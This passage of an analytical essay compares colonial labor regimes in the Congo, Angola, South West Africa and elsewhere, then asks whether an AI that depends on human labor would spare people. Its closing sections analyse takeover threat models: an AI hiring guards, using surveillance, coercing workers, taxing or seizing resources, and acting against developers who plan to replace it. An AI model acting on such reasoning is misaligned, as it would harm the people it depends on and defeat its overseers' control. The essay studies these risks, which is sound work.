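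The company first used force to get workers. In 1910 it got a government-backed recruiting agency, and officials and chiefs decided how many men each village would supply. By one account, recruiters asked for twice as many men as they needed because half would run away, and chiefs picked those they disliked or those least able to resist. Officials then sent the recruits on in chains. Between 1913 and 1917, 70 to 140 of every 1,000 mine workers died each year. At those rates, a group of 1,000 men would have lost about 200 to 360 over three years. In 1922 the government legalized whipping workers who broke their contracts.

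Union Minière's record suggests that a long time horizon is not enough to make an employer protect its workers' lives. The company needed 10,000 to 20,000 workers and planned far ahead, yet it let them die at rates comparable to those of an epidemic. It could do so because it did not yet pay the full cost of replacing them. The state helped to supply men from inside the Congo, and nearly half of the workforce in the early 1920s came from Northern Rhodesia, the British colony to the south.

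From 1925 the Rhodesian government limited recruitment for Katanga because it wanted the men for its own new copper mines. Rhodesians fell from 41 per cent of Union Minière's workforce in 1923–25 to 23 per cent in 1926–27. Juif and Frankema examined the effect on pay by working out how many times a full year's wage, including food rations, would buy a family's bare necessities. A result of 1 means the family could just survive. The figure for Katanga was between 1 and 2 in the early 1920s. Real wages nearly doubled between 1926 and 1931, and by the late 1950s the figure was 7 or 8, among the highest for manual workers in sub-Saharan Africa.

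The company also began settling miners near the mines with their wives and children, and spent money on housing, schools and medical care. This cost less than constantly recruiting new men, and it kept workers long enough to learn skilled jobs. Some of the change had started before the Rhodesian limits took effect. By 1925 a married miner with two children received family rations of more than 10,000 calories a day.

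The Depression shows what happened when there were more men than jobs. Copper prices collapsed, and Union Minière's African workforce fell from about 18,500 in 1930 to 5,000 in 1932. Juif and Frankema report that mining companies could now disregard conditions in the workers' compounds, and that accidents increased. In 1932 the companies on both sides of the border agreed to coordinate wages, and real pay did not rise again until the Second World War. But it stayed above the level of the early 1920s, partly because food became cheaper.

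So labor scarcity improved treatment in Katanga, but only after workers became expensive to replace and a second employer wanted them. Those two changes came almost together, so the wage figures don't show how much each contributed. The figures are also calculated as if everyone worked 312 shifts a year, when many migrants worked 100 to 200, and they measure pay, not freedom or health. In December 1941, soldiers shot dead dozens of Katanga's miners during a strike, even though the miners were already well paid by African standards.

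South Africa's gold mines also depended on African workers for decades, yet real wages there were only about 10 per cent higher in 1961 than in 1926. In Katanga's mines, real wages roughly quadrupled between 1926 and 1956. Juif and Frankema leave the reasons for the difference open, but the comparison shows that a long and profitable dependence on workers does not necessarily raise their pay.

### Hospitals and forced recruitment

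Belgian officials worried about using up the population. In the 1920s, government labor commissions recommended limits on the share of able-bodied men that recruiters could take from a district. Medical teams traveled the country to find and treat people with sleeping sickness. These were real changes from Leopold's time, and officials defended them partly as a way to protect the labor supply. It is hard to tell how much the shortage of workers contributed to the health campaigns, because better drugs appeared in the same years and neighboring colonies ran similar programs.

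Conditions at Leverville, in the southwest, give reason to doubt that such measures prove good treatment. The British soap manufacturer Lord Leverhulme founded this palm oil concession in 1911 and meant it to be a model of benevolent business. It had two fine hospitals and brick-built camps for workers, but it never had enough volunteers to climb the palms and cut the fruit. Benoît Henriet describes how it got workers in *An indescribable ugliness*, a chapter of his 2021 history of the company.

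Forced recruitment was illegal, so officials avoided the term. In 1928 the minister of colonies wrote that recruitment had to be free, but that the administration had a duty to make "propaganda" for wage labor, and that its junior staff could intervene more directly during a period of transition. Others called this "the method of authority". Eugène Jungers, a judge who investigated a revolt in the region in 1931, reported more bluntly that in the Kandale territory, after fifteen years of the company's presence, recruits came only through direct compulsion by officials and chiefs. The district commissioner set each territory a quota of men.

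Jungers urged the government to look beyond the hospitals and brick houses that the company showed its guests. In one village of imported workers, he found the most miserable huts he had seen in twenty years in the Congo. Paul Raingeard de la Bletière, a French doctor who ran vaccination campaigns for the colonial administration, wrote in 1932 that prison and the whip kept men working for the palm oil companies. *An indescribable ugliness* adds that the company illegally used women and children to carry heavy loads.

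These witnesses wrote after a revolt or in anger, and the company's papers contain little about coercion, so nobody can calculate what share of the workforce came unwillingly. But the witnesses had no obvious reason to invent the quotas, and senior officials used euphemisms for the same practice. Leverville depended on its workers as much as the copper mines did, and for as long. Its treatment of them may have differed because a new man could cut palm fruit without the training that a mine increasingly required, and because the company did not have to offer terms that would attract volunteers as long as the district commissioner kept sending men.

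## Did other rulers and traders who needed local labor behave the same way?

Many did not, at least in the rubber trade. In 1900 the largest rubber exporters in Africa were the Congo Free State, Angola, the Gold Coast (now part of Ghana) and French Guinea. All four sold wild rubber that Africans gathered, in the same boom and to the same industries. But outside the Free State, Europeans mostly bought the rubber from African traders, who had bought it from the people who collected it.

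Some other rulers and companies that were short of workers were as brutal as Leopold's regime. A rubber company in the Amazon tortured and killed its gatherers, and the German army worked thousands of prisoners to death in South West Africa while settlers complained that they could not find labor. Others who needed workers treated them very differently, and comparing the cases gives some idea of what else affected how workers were treated.

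### Merchants on the Gold Coast and in Guinea

Rubber exports from the Gold Coast, a British colony, grew twenty-five-fold between 1884 and 1898. Dumett (1971), in *The rubber trade of the Gold Coast and Asante*, gives most of the credit to African merchants, middlemen and producers, and little to European firms or the government. Much of the rubber came from Asante, an inland kingdom. Arhin (1972), in *The Ashanti Rubber Trade with the Gold Coast in the Eighteen-Nineties*, found that agents of European firms, independent traders, and producers selling their own rubber all took it to the coast, so a gatherer who disliked one trader's offer could try another.

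Buyers still bargained hard. In October 1883 John Sarbah, an African merchant, expected some villagers to refuse sixpence a measure for their latex. In a letter that Dumett quotes, he ordered all his laborers to start "filching the milk themselves" if they did, until the villagers accepted his price. But he had no armed guards in the villages to make people collect latex for him.

Some of the money stayed with the producers. Dumett found that families in Asante put their savings from rubber into cocoa farming, which later became the colony's main business. He relied partly on 1969 interviews with elderly former producers, who said they had borrowed at high interest less often than British officials reported. Families that did well may be overrepresented among those interviewed seventy years later.

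The British government tried to take control of land in the Gold Coast much as Leopold had in the Congo. A bill of 1894 would have given the Crown the colony's "waste" land, forests and minerals. Chiefs, lawyers and merchants fought it, and then fought a milder bill in 1897. They sent three delegates to London, Jacob Sey, T. F. E. Jones and George Hughes, all of whom Dumett lists among the leading African merchants. The government dropped the plan in 1898. When Leopold claimed the forests of the Abir concession, the villagers had no local allies with the money or connections to lobby a government in Europe.

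The rubber trade also involved force. Arhin links its growth to slaves whom Asante traders bought from Samori Touré, a ruler farther north who took many captives in his wars. So some of the people who tapped and carried rubber were probably slaves, and competition among rubber buyers would have benefited the owners rather than the slaves.

In Upper Guinea, the inland part of French Guinea, local collectors and Muslim traders ran the rubber trade until 1901. They sent the rubber to the British port of Freetown, although the French claimed the territory it came from (Osborn 2004, *'Rubber Fever', Commerce and French Colonial Rule in Upper Guinée, 1890–1913*). European merchant houses entered the long-distance trade after 1901. Collectors often hid sand or stones in the rubber to make it heavier, and French officials struggled to stop them.

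### Angola's rubber caravans

People in the central highlands of Angola remembered the 1880s and 1890s as a time when they had plenty of clothes. The Ovimbundu, who lived there, bought rubber from their neighbours to the east and south, mainly the Ganguela, and carried it to Portuguese merchants on the coast (Ball 2000, *A "Time of Clothes"*). To make the rubber, the Ganguela dried the underground stems of a low shrub in the sun and beat them to loosen the bark.

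In 1900 a pound of rubber sold for about 3 pence in eastern Angola, 15 pence on the coast and 17 pence in London. Gatherers got about 18 per cent of the London price, caravan traders 71 per cent before their costs, and exporters 12 per cent. Abir's gatherers got about 2.5 per cent of the European price when it was 10 francs a kilogram. The Angolan figures are rough. In 1893, traders in the far east of Angola paid one yard of cloth for a pound of rubber that would buy two yards on the coast, so gatherers sometimes got half the coastal price.

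Portuguese merchants had to compete for the caravans. Thirty-one trading firms opened in the port of Benguela alone between 1886 and 1900. Their agents walked up to three days inland to meet approaching caravans and offered the leaders gifts to bring their rubber to a particular firm. The merchants complained, and in 1894 a government commission condemned the practice and set up a board to regulate prices so that Portuguese traders would make more money.

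Portuguese officials also wanted more control over the gatherers. In 1890 a commission in Lisbon recommended taking direct charge of the districts that produced rubber. Nothing came of it, which Ball attributes to the colonial government's corruption and chronic shortage of money. In 1898 a government journal held up Leopold's Congo as an example of what rubber could do for a colony. The gatherers in Angola were free to sell their rubber partly because the Portuguese were weak. If Portuguese officials had been able to take over the trade, they probably would not have treated the gatherers better than Leopold's officials treated those in the Congo.

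The same Portuguese government ran a labor system close to slavery, in which dealers shipped tens of thousands of Angolans to cocoa plantations on the island colony of São Tomé. The workers could not refuse their contracts, and hardly any came back. São Tomé's planters needed these workers at least as much as the merchants of Benguela needed rubber gatherers, but the workers could not leave the island or work for anyone else.

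Ovimbundu traders also put their rubber profits into slaves. An American missionary described in 1889 how a man could start with two pieces of cloth, trade them for rubber, and after a few journeys buy ivory and a slave to carry it, then sell both at the coast. African control of the trade was good for the traders and probably tolerable for most gatherers, but it did not protect people who were already enslaved.

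Free gatherers were no more careful with rubber plants than Abir's were. According to Ball, nobody in Angola tried to conserve or replant them, and destructive tapping had exhausted the rubber trees inland from the Gold Coast by the end of the 1880s. But free gatherers and Abir's fared differently once the plants were gone. Gold Coast traders moved on to the forests of Asante, and some Asante producers later turned to cocoa, while Abir kept demanding rubber.

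### Two prices on the Kwango river

The Kwango river formed part of the border between the Free State and Angola. The same peoples lived on both banks and traded in the same rubber, so comparing the two sides is the closest thing to an experiment that the rubber boom offers.

*The Economics of the Kwango Rubber Trade, c. 1900* (Vos 2003) reports that European firms at Makela, the main market on the Angolan side, paid 600 reis for a kilogram of root rubber. After transport costs from the border, a seller kept the equivalent of 2.74 francs. The Free State paid 0.70 francs for the same rubber.

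| Place | Who received the money | Francs per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Abir concession, 1897 | Gatherer, in goods | 0.25 |
| Eastern Angola, 1900 | Gatherer | about 0.70 |
| Kwango, sold to the Free State | Gatherer or trader | 0.70 |
| Kwango, sold at Makela | Usually a trader, after transport | 2.74 |

Most sellers at Makela were traders from Zombo, a district in northern Angola, so the gatherers must have received less than 2.74 francs. But the gap was easily large enough for a trader to outbid the state and still make a profit.

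People responded to it in large numbers. In 1905 an official estimate put the rubber smuggled across the Kwango at 600 tons a year. A 1904 estimate was 900 tons, but Vos prefers the lower one because it fits the customs figures better. About 430 of the 600 tons would have gone through Makela. A porter carried at most 20 kg and made up to four trips a year, so moving the Makela rubber would have taken more than 5,000 porters.

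Whole villages moved to the Angolan bank, and a Free State official called it an "exodus". The people of one village, Kimbinda, kept crossing the river to tend their crops and trade. They lost much less by moving than a family in the middle of the Abir concession would have.

The state sent soldiers to guard the crossings, and they often fought with the villagers. In 1902 they arrested two men for "fraud", which here meant taking rubber out without paying export duty. The inspector who wrote the 1904 report instead recommended that the state send its own buyers to the places where people made the rubber, with the same goods that the firms in Makela offered. Vos doubts that the state would ever have matched the price. Still, it is striking that a Free State official proposed to compete for rubber at all, and he did so in a district where people could take it elsewhere.

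The prices in eastern Angola also help show whether terror was profitable. On the earlier estimates, force saved the concession companies money only if volunteers would have wanted more than 0.75 francs per kilogram. The Ganguela gathered rubber for about 0.70. If men in the Abir concession would have accepted that price, the company gained almost nothing by having them flogged. But they might well have wanted more, since making rubber in dry grassland is easier than spending nights in a swamp looking for vines. Volunteers could also stop when they had enough cloth, and Abir's agents wanted far more rubber than they would have gathered by then.

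### The French Congo copies Leopold

In 1899 the French colonial ministry, following Leopold's model, granted companies concessions covering most of the French Congo. Two British firms, Hatton and Cookson and John Holt, had owned about half of the main trading stations there. Cookey (1966), in *The Concession Policy in the French Congo and the British Reaction, 1898–1906*, describes how the two firms were then treated as squatters and taken to court. Berenson (2018), in *The Politics of Atrocity*, adds that the concession companies confiscated Holt's rubber. Africans could no longer sell to rival merchants.

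Within a few years, officials in the French Congo were using the Free State's methods. In 1904 they seized 58 women and 10 children from Mongoumba, a village that had not delivered enough rubber for its tax, and shut them in a hut in Bangui. Félicien Challaye, a teacher who travelled with the French government's inquiry the next year, reported that 45 of the women and two of the children died.

That inquiry followed a scandal over a different crime. In 1903 an official named Fernand Gaud had killed a prisoner, Papka, by tying a stick of dynamite to his back and lighting it. Berenson shows that when French newspapers reported the killing in 1905, they got many details wrong, including the date and the number of Europeans involved. Government newspapers called Gaud and his superior, Georges Toqué, madmen. Former colonial officials told the *Petit Parisien*, the country's largest daily, that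 such things happened all the time. The government already knew that its own inspectors had repeatedly reported abuses in the colony since 1893.

The earliest of those reports apparently predates the concessions, so the companies can't have caused all the violence. Gaud and Toqué did not work for a rubber company either. The army needed porters on the supply route to Chad, which ran through their district, and officials there took women and children hostage to make men carry loads.

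French Guinea and the French Congo are useful to compare because the same ministry in Paris ran both. No atrocities on the scale of those in the French Congo's rubber trade are known in Guinea, where gatherers could sell to competing traders, although officials there also forced men to work as porters and on the railway. The monopoly in the French Congo is one likely reason for the difference. But Guinea also had long-established African merchants and a British port nearby, which would have made a monopoly much harder to enforce. The French may have granted concessions where they expected little effective opposition.

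### The Putumayo

Labor was scarcer in the Putumayo, the Amazon rubber district that Taussig wrote about. Both Peru and Colombia claimed the district. Julio César Arana, a Peruvian merchant, depended on the Huitoto, Bora and other forest peoples to collect his rubber there. In 1907 he registered his business in London as the Peruvian Amazon Company, with several British directors.

Casement, by then a consul in Brazil, investigated the company for the British government in 1910. He found the same system he had seen in the Congo, with quotas, hostages, floggings and armed guards drawn from other peoples. Station managers earned a commission on the rubber they collected, as Abir's agents had. When people fled across the Caquetá river towards Colombia, managers sent armed parties to bring them back.

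A common estimate is that 30,000 people died for about 4,000 tons of rubber between 1900 and 1911, or one death for every 133 kg. Nobody had counted the population, so the figure is no more reliable than the early guesses about the Congo. Casement's evidence that killings took place is much stronger, because he questioned men from Barbados whom the company had hired as overseers, and several admitted to crimes.

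Several traders had worked in the Putumayo before Arana, but their rivalry did not help the gatherers. Colombian traders had also used force, and they treated groups of people in debt to them as property they could sell. Arana bought out most of these traders, and in January 1908 his men and Peruvian soldiers attacked two of the remaining posts. A trader who wanted more gatherers captured them or took them from a rival, so he did not have to offer them a better price. Merchants in Benguela, by contrast, competed for rubber that the sellers were free to take elsewhere.

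### The Herero

In German South West Africa, now Namibia, settlers wanted African land and cattle as well as labor. The Herero, a cattle-keeping people in the center of the country, rose against German rule in January 1904 and killed more than a hundred settlers and soldiers. Some Germans called for the extermination of the Herero.

Theodor Leutwein, the governor, objected in February, writing that the colony needed the Herero as cattle raisers and above all as laborers, and that it would be enough to make them "politically dead". Paul Rohrbach, the official in charge of settlement, also thought that destroying the colony's labor force was economic madness. The government in Berlin nevertheless gave command to General Lothar von Trotha, who defeated the Herero at Waterberg in August and drove them into the Omaheke desert, where thousands died of thirst. On 2 October he ordered his troops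 to shoot every Herero man found in the colony, armed or not, and to drive women and children away by firing on them.

In November the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, asked the Kaiser to lift the order. He argued that it was unchristian, that the army could not carry it out, that it would ruin the colony's economy because farms and mines could not do without African workers, and that it would damage Germany's reputation. The Kaiser agreed in December. The need for labor therefore had some influence, but it was one argument among several, and most of the campaign's victims were probably dead by then.

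Bülow then told Trotha to put the surviving Herero in camps and make them work. The army used some prisoners itself and hired others out to companies building railways and unloading ships. By an official German count, 7,682 of about 17,000 Herero and Nama prisoners died between October 1904 and March 1907. The Nama were a people from the south who had joined the war later. If every prisoner had been in the camps for all 29 months, the death rate would have been about 22 per cent a year. Most arrived after October 1904, so the real rate must have been higher. The death rate at the Katanga mines in their worst years was between 7 and 14 per cent.

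Conditions were worst at Shark Island, a cold and windy camp off the port of Lüderitz. Of 1,795 people sent there from September 1906, 1,032 had died by the following April. Of 2,014 prisoners who worked on the railway inland from Lüderitz, 1,359 died in a year and a half.

All this happened while the colony was short of workers. A company that hired prisoners lost little when they died, because it could ask the army for more. Hans Tecklenburg, the deputy governor, argued in 1905 that the more the Herero suffered, the less they and their descendants would want to rebel again. The government of South West Africa needed the labor of people it feared, and fear was often the stronger motive.

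Ludwig von Estorff, who took command of the troops in 1907, had the prisoners on Shark Island moved to the mainland as a matter of conscience. He had given some of them his word when they surrendered.

After the war the government made sure the survivors would have to work for Germans. Regulations in 1907 made Africans carry passes and kept them from owning land or cattle without the governor's permission. A Herero man could no longer live from his own herd, so he had little choice but to work on a settler's farm. The colony's 1911 census found about 15,000 Herero. Estimates of their prewar number run from 60,000 to 80,000, but these are only guesses. Employers had to bring in workers from Ovamboland, in the far north.

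### Where settlers wanted the land

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe thought a different logic applied where colonists came to stay. In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), he argued that settlers wanted land above all, and the people already living on it were in the way. He called the result a "logic of elimination". Settlers could end these people's claim to the land by killing them, driving them out, breaking up their common land into private plots, or taking their children away to raise them as Europeans.

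Wolfe supported this by arguing that American definitions of race fit white Americans' desire for Black people's labor and Native Americans' land. Slave owners profited from every additional slave, and under the rules that grew up around slavery, a single Black ancestor could make someone Black. Officials gained from having fewer Native Americans, who had claims to land, and often stopped counting people as Native once they had enough white ancestors.

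Tasmania is among the clearest cases of colonists who had little need for local labor. The British arrived in 1803 and turned the best hunting grounds into sheep pasture, using convicts rather than the several thousand Aboriginal people on the island to do the work. Settlers and soldiers fought the Aboriginal people through the 1820s, and in 1830 the governor sent more than 2,000 men across the country in a line to drive them out. By 1835 the government had moved nearly all the survivors, around 200 people, to Flinders Island. Only 47 of the exiles were left in 1847.

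California is harder to fit into Wolfe's scheme because the need for Native labor there changed. In the summer of 1848, early in the gold rush, the military governor reported that about 4,000 people were digging for gold and that more than half were Native Californians, many of them working for white employers. Then tens of thousands of men arrived. White miners drove the Native miners out, and the state began to pay militias to hunt Native people. Benjamin Madley, in *An American Genocide* (2016), estimates that the Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873 through disease, hunger and killing.

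The killing increased after employers had found other workers, as one would expect if dependence had given Native people some protection. But the newcomers also brought far more competition for land and food, which could also have led to violence. Employers who needed Native workers did not necessarily treat them well. An 1850 law let employers buy the labor of Native people convicted of vagrancy, and officials in Los Angeles auctioned it by the week.

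Robin D. G. Kelley, an American historian, criticised Wolfe in 2017 for leaving out Africa. In South Africa, he argued, settlers wanted both the land and the labor. They took most of the land partly because people who could no longer farm would have to work in mines and on white farms. The German regulations of 1907 had the same purpose. Kelley's objection means that we cannot divide colonies into those that wanted land and those that wanted workers, and assume that people in the second group were safe. Other critics think Wolfe made elimination sound inevitable and paid too little attention to how Indigenous people resisted, negotiated and survived.

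### How far the comparisons go

Wolfe's cases and the debate over the Herero suggest that rulers who need people's work have a reason not to get rid of them all. Fear, hatred or greed for land can outweigh that reason, as happened in South West Africa for most of 1904. Rulers who do act on it may spare people only to exploit them. The Germans held prisoners at Shark Island because they had decided to use the survivors for labor instead of shooting them.

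Rulers and traders' treatment of workers seems to have depended more on whether the workers could refuse or sell to someone else than on how much their labor was needed. The border on the Kwango is the best evidence for this, because so much else was the same on both sides. The other rubber regions also fit this pattern, except for the slaves who worked there. So does the copper belt, where wages rose once Rhodesian mine operators wanted to hire the same men.

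These cases are weak evidence about causes. The Putumayo and South West Africa are well known because so many people died there, so they show that a need for labor can fail to protect workers, but not how often it fails. The evidence from the peaceful rubber regions is skewed toward success, because historians such as Dumett and Ball set out to show that Africans had run the trade well, and they had better records of merchants than of gatherers or slaves. The cases also influenced each other, since the French copied Leopold and the Portuguese admired him.

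It is also hard to tell whether free trade protected people or survived because they could already protect themselves. On the Gold Coast, rich African merchants defeated the land bills. In Angola, the Ovimbundu had run caravans to the coast for decades before the rubber boom, and the Portuguese broke their independence only in a war that began in 1902. The villages in the Abir concession had no such merchants or kings, so letting in rival buyers might have helped them less than open trade helped the Ovimbundu.

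## What does the Congo imply about an AI that needs people?

An AI system that killed everyone while people still ran its power stations would soon stop working. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to wipe out humanity, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with such a system could look like everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied in an essay that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI that still depended on people.

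Data centers get electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. Their chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Each step depends on a few firms, whose engineers learned much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience. An AI might work out how to do this work, but it could not be sure of its skills without practising them. AI Impacts thinks people would notice the practice, because an AI that makes its own chips is easier to detect than one that lies about its goals.

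The dependence argument is that an AI would not harm people if it needed them to keep its hardware, power and supply chains running. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) attributes the idea to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested that machines that could not exist without people might be kind to them.

The argument applies only until AI systems become self-sufficient, meaning they could maintain and replace their own physical infrastructure without human work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra tests for this by asking whether AI systems would keep themselves going, with robots running the mines and factories, if a plague killed all humans.

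### Three conclusions from one premise

People draw at least three conclusions from an AI's dependence on humans: it would not exterminate humanity, it would not harm people badly, and it would cooperate with them on fair terms. A ruler could easily avoid exterminating people while still harming them badly and denying them fair terms.

AI Impacts defends only the claim about extermination. It concedes that an AI could enslave the people with the necessary skills until it had learned to do without them, and replies only that controlling so many people in so many places would be harder than persuading a smaller group. Leopold's few officials faced much the same difficulty, and they got around it by arming some Congolese and taking others hostage.

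*The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, starts from the same premise and reaches the most hopeful conclusion. It argues that rational AIs will cooperate peacefully out of self-interest, because without people they would lose their electricity. It compares humanity to the plants and animals that people depend on and therefore raise in abundance. One commenter replied that most of these animals are livestock. People's need for chickens has made chickens numerous without giving them good lives, and in the Congo the need for rubber gatherers did not even stop their numbers from falling.

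The economist Henry Thompson defends a version of the claim about serious harm in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). He assumes an AI far stronger than humans that gives no weight to their welfare and wants only resources. He argues that even this AI would usually stop short of taking everything, because people with nothing left produce less. In his account, an AI with no rivals would still tax people as a rational autocrat does, or own them as a rational slave-owner does, but it would leave them enough to stay productive.

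### Institutions that needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well because they needed human work and thought. Governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers, which gave them reasons to build schools and widen the vote. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police, and those people can refuse orders or join a coup. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have done terrible things, but think that those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. They fear that AI will remove this limit by doing the work people do now.

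*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on their paper, makes the point more bluntly, saying that the system has to keep people around to do the work "for now."

Leopold's state needed the labor of a whole population but spent almost nothing on the people. The governments described in *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly needed cooperation as well as labor. They relied on citizens who paid taxes without soldiers forcing them to and on recruits who were willing to fight. Leopold could get rubber from people who hated him, so he had no reason to win them over.

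Leopold did need his soldiers' loyalty. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its security forces come from. Leopold's officials avoided this problem by stationing men far from home, among people they had no ties to.

The idea that harmful systems eventually collapse offers little comfort either. Abir lasted 14 years and the Free State 23, and a collapse that comes only after a million or more people have been lost does little to protect them.

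The main warning in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people will be less safe once nobody needs them, and the Congo does not refute it. The Congo is evidence that rulers can need people and still treat them badly. The warning requires something closer to the claim that rulers treat people well *only* if they need them, which is compatible with what happened in the Congo.

That second rule has exceptions too. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, compares future governments with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most citizens of those states live in abject poverty because the state doesn't need their labor. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend much of their oil income on their citizens. Both economies rely heavily on migrant workers, who have far fewer rights and are worse off than citizens, even though the two countries could more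 easily do without their citizens' labor.

### Needing work and needing goodwill

The Congo is consistent with the claim that an AI that depended on people would not exterminate them. Leopold's state killed people to make others work, and as far as anyone can tell it never aimed to kill all the Congolese. This supports the claim only modestly, because Leopold may never have wanted to exterminate anyone. German South West Africa is a harder test, because some Germans did want extermination. The need for labor there helped get Trotha's extermination order withdrawn, but only after two months. Trotha, an army commander who did not need workers himself, had acted against the interests of the colony, which needed them.

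A population can also suffer enormous losses without being exterminated. The lowest estimate for the Congo is a fall from 11.2 million to 10 million people, or about 11 per cent. The same proportion of today's world population would be nearly 900 million people. This comparison shows how much harm is compatible with the conclusion that AI Impacts defends, though it is not a forecast.

The Congo contradicts the other two conclusions as general rules. Leopold depended on Congolese labor about as completely as a ruler can, and his companies still flogged, starved and killed the people who supplied it. The hopeful argument is mistaken because an employer who needs people's work needs their goodwill only if he can't get the work without it.

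In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of bargaining. He argues that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. When the stronger side can make failure painful, the weaker side may accept a deal that leaves it worse off than if the two had never met. Mohseni uses this argument to criticise a hope expressed by several well-known people, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote that people who remain indispensable "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making".

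In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People's payoff from a share *x* is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* measures how productive the resources are in human hands. Before the AI, people have everything and *s* is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. Suppose the AI raises *s* to 4, people need a tenth of the resources to keep working, and the AI produces nothing without people.

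With these invented numbers, the AI could keep three quarters of the resources and leave people exactly as well off as before by giving them the other quarter. But if it has nearly all the bargaining power, and people would lose half their former payoff without a deal, it has to offer them little more than the tenth. Their payoff then drops to about 0.33, roughly half of what it was, even though the AI depends on them completely.

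Abir treated its rubber gatherers worse than the AI in Mohseni's model would treat people. In the model, output falls as soon as people get less than they need to keep working. Abir left men too little time to grow food, but its rubber output still rose for years.

Someone strong enough to steal may also be strong enough to force people to produce, which Thompson overlooks. Thompson thinks people would have some power even over an AI with no long-term interest in them, because they could produce only what they needed to live on. The AI could not steal goods that did not exist yet, so it would have to pay in advance if it wanted more. A Congolese villager who stayed at home and farmed likewise had no rubber for anyone to take, but Abir's sentries seized his wife to make him collect some.

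### Whether force would be cheap for an AI

An AI without robots could not whip anyone itself, so it would have to get some people to threaten others. Leopold had to do the same because he had so few Europeans in the Congo. Abir's sentries cost about 36 francs a year each because they lived off the villages they guarded. An AI that controlled money could also hire guards, or let them profit at other people's expense.

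An AI that needs people could probably watch them more easily than Abir did. The company had to keep an armed man in a village to find out who had stayed at home, whereas an AI could learn much the same from cameras and phone records. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance wider and more accurate, and to take over work that police and soldiers now do. Each of these changes would make force easier to use.

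At first, though, force would be hard for an AI to use. The Congolese villagers had spears and old muskets, and no court would help them. An AI that threatened an engineer's family would have to deal with police, armies and people who could cut off its power. It could use force easily only after it had gained a good deal of control, or had found a government or company willing to use force on its behalf.

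### Chips are not rubber

Fenoaltea argued that fear works better for tasks that need effort than for those that need care. Chip-making needs great care. A modern chip factory costs many billions of dollars and employs a few thousand people, so each works with more than a million dollars' worth of delicate equipment. The American slaves in Fenoaltea's comparison worked with property worth about $200. A frightened or resentful engineer could do enormous damage and make it look like an accident.

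This is one of the best reasons to expect an AI to treat at least some people better than Abir treated its gatherers, but it does not rule out coercion. In the Soviet Union under Stalin, imprisoned engineers designed aircraft under guard. They lived in much better conditions than prisoners in ordinary labor camps, and they got decent food because their work required a clear head.

Not all the work behind a chip requires such care. Someone has to mine copper, pour concrete and drive trucks, and an employer can count or weigh much of what these workers do. At Potosí, the mine owners forced men to carry the ore and paid free men to cut it. An AI might likewise offer good terms to the engineers it could not risk upsetting and use force on the miners.

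An AI that could see how hard someone was working would have less reason than Abir's agents to punish people for bad luck. But it could also check more of the work, which would make force practical in jobs where owners once had to rely on trust.

### Who could not be replaced?

A rubber gatherer had about 47,000 possible replacements on Abir's lists. The engineers who keep a chip factory running have far fewer, and AI Impacts notes that the number of key firms at each step is small. If the engineers stopped work together, they could do serious damage, which would give them much more leverage than any village in the Congo had.

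That leverage would not automatically protect anyone else. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however much the AI needs the product. The benefit goes to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. In his example, a small group with that control stays better off than before until the AI is almost independent, while everybody else has to start relying on the AI's concern for them much earlier.

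An AI might not need most people. It would need the workers in its supply chain and those who feed, house, teach and treat them. Nobody knows how many people that is, though the number could be very large because the modern economy is so interconnected. The dependence argument gives no reason to think anyone else would be safe. Leopold's need for people was unusually broad, since nearly any healthy man in the right forest could gather rubber.

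Rulers who depend on workers who are hard to replace also have a reason to find a replacement. When the porters on the road around the rapids revolted, a company was already building the railway that would replace them. A commenter on *The AI apocalypse myth* gives the modern example of Uber, which needed human drivers to make money but tried to develop driverless cars anyway.

### A patient AI with a deadline

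Much of the damage in the Congo came from people who would soon leave, such as agents on three-year contracts and sentries who left after one year. Thompson expects a very powerful AI to be more patient. It has no natural lifespan and can be backed up, so most of its existence lies in the future, and it would lose a great deal if it ruined the people it taxed.

In his model, such an AI can steal everything and get *S* once, but only a small amount, *s*, in each later period, because people who have lost everything stop producing much. Or it can tax them and get a moderate *T* every time. It does better by taxing when:

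*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Here *δ* (delta) is the value today of a gain of 1 in the next period. With invented values of *S* = 100, *T* = 50 and *s* = 20, and periods of one year, the AI prefers to tax if *δ* is at least 0.625. Any reasonably patient planner would have a *δ* at least that high.

The result depends on how soon theft reduces output, which took years in the Congo. If stealing brings in 100 a year for ten years and 20 a year after that, the condition becomes *δ*¹⁰(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, and *δ* has to be at least 0.954. An AI that could earn more than about 5 per cent a year by putting its gains to other uses would steal.

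A long-lived AI could also have a short horizon for its dealings with people, because it may expect to need them for much less time than it expects to exist. In the earlier comparison of harsh and mild rule, harsh rule earned more in total over any period shorter than about nineteen years. An AI that expected to become self-sufficient in ten years would have no labor-supply reason to care about its workers' health after that. Abir's director was in the same position with his gatherers once he could see the vines running out.

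An AI might not expect to last long either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system that knows its developers are about to replace it may urgently act against them, even if its plan might fail. Leopold was in a similar position in the 1890s. Belgium had the right to annex his colony within a few years, which gave him a reason to take his profits early. Thompson warns that designing AIs to care only about the near future could have the same effect, although some researchers recommend this to make them less likely to seek power.

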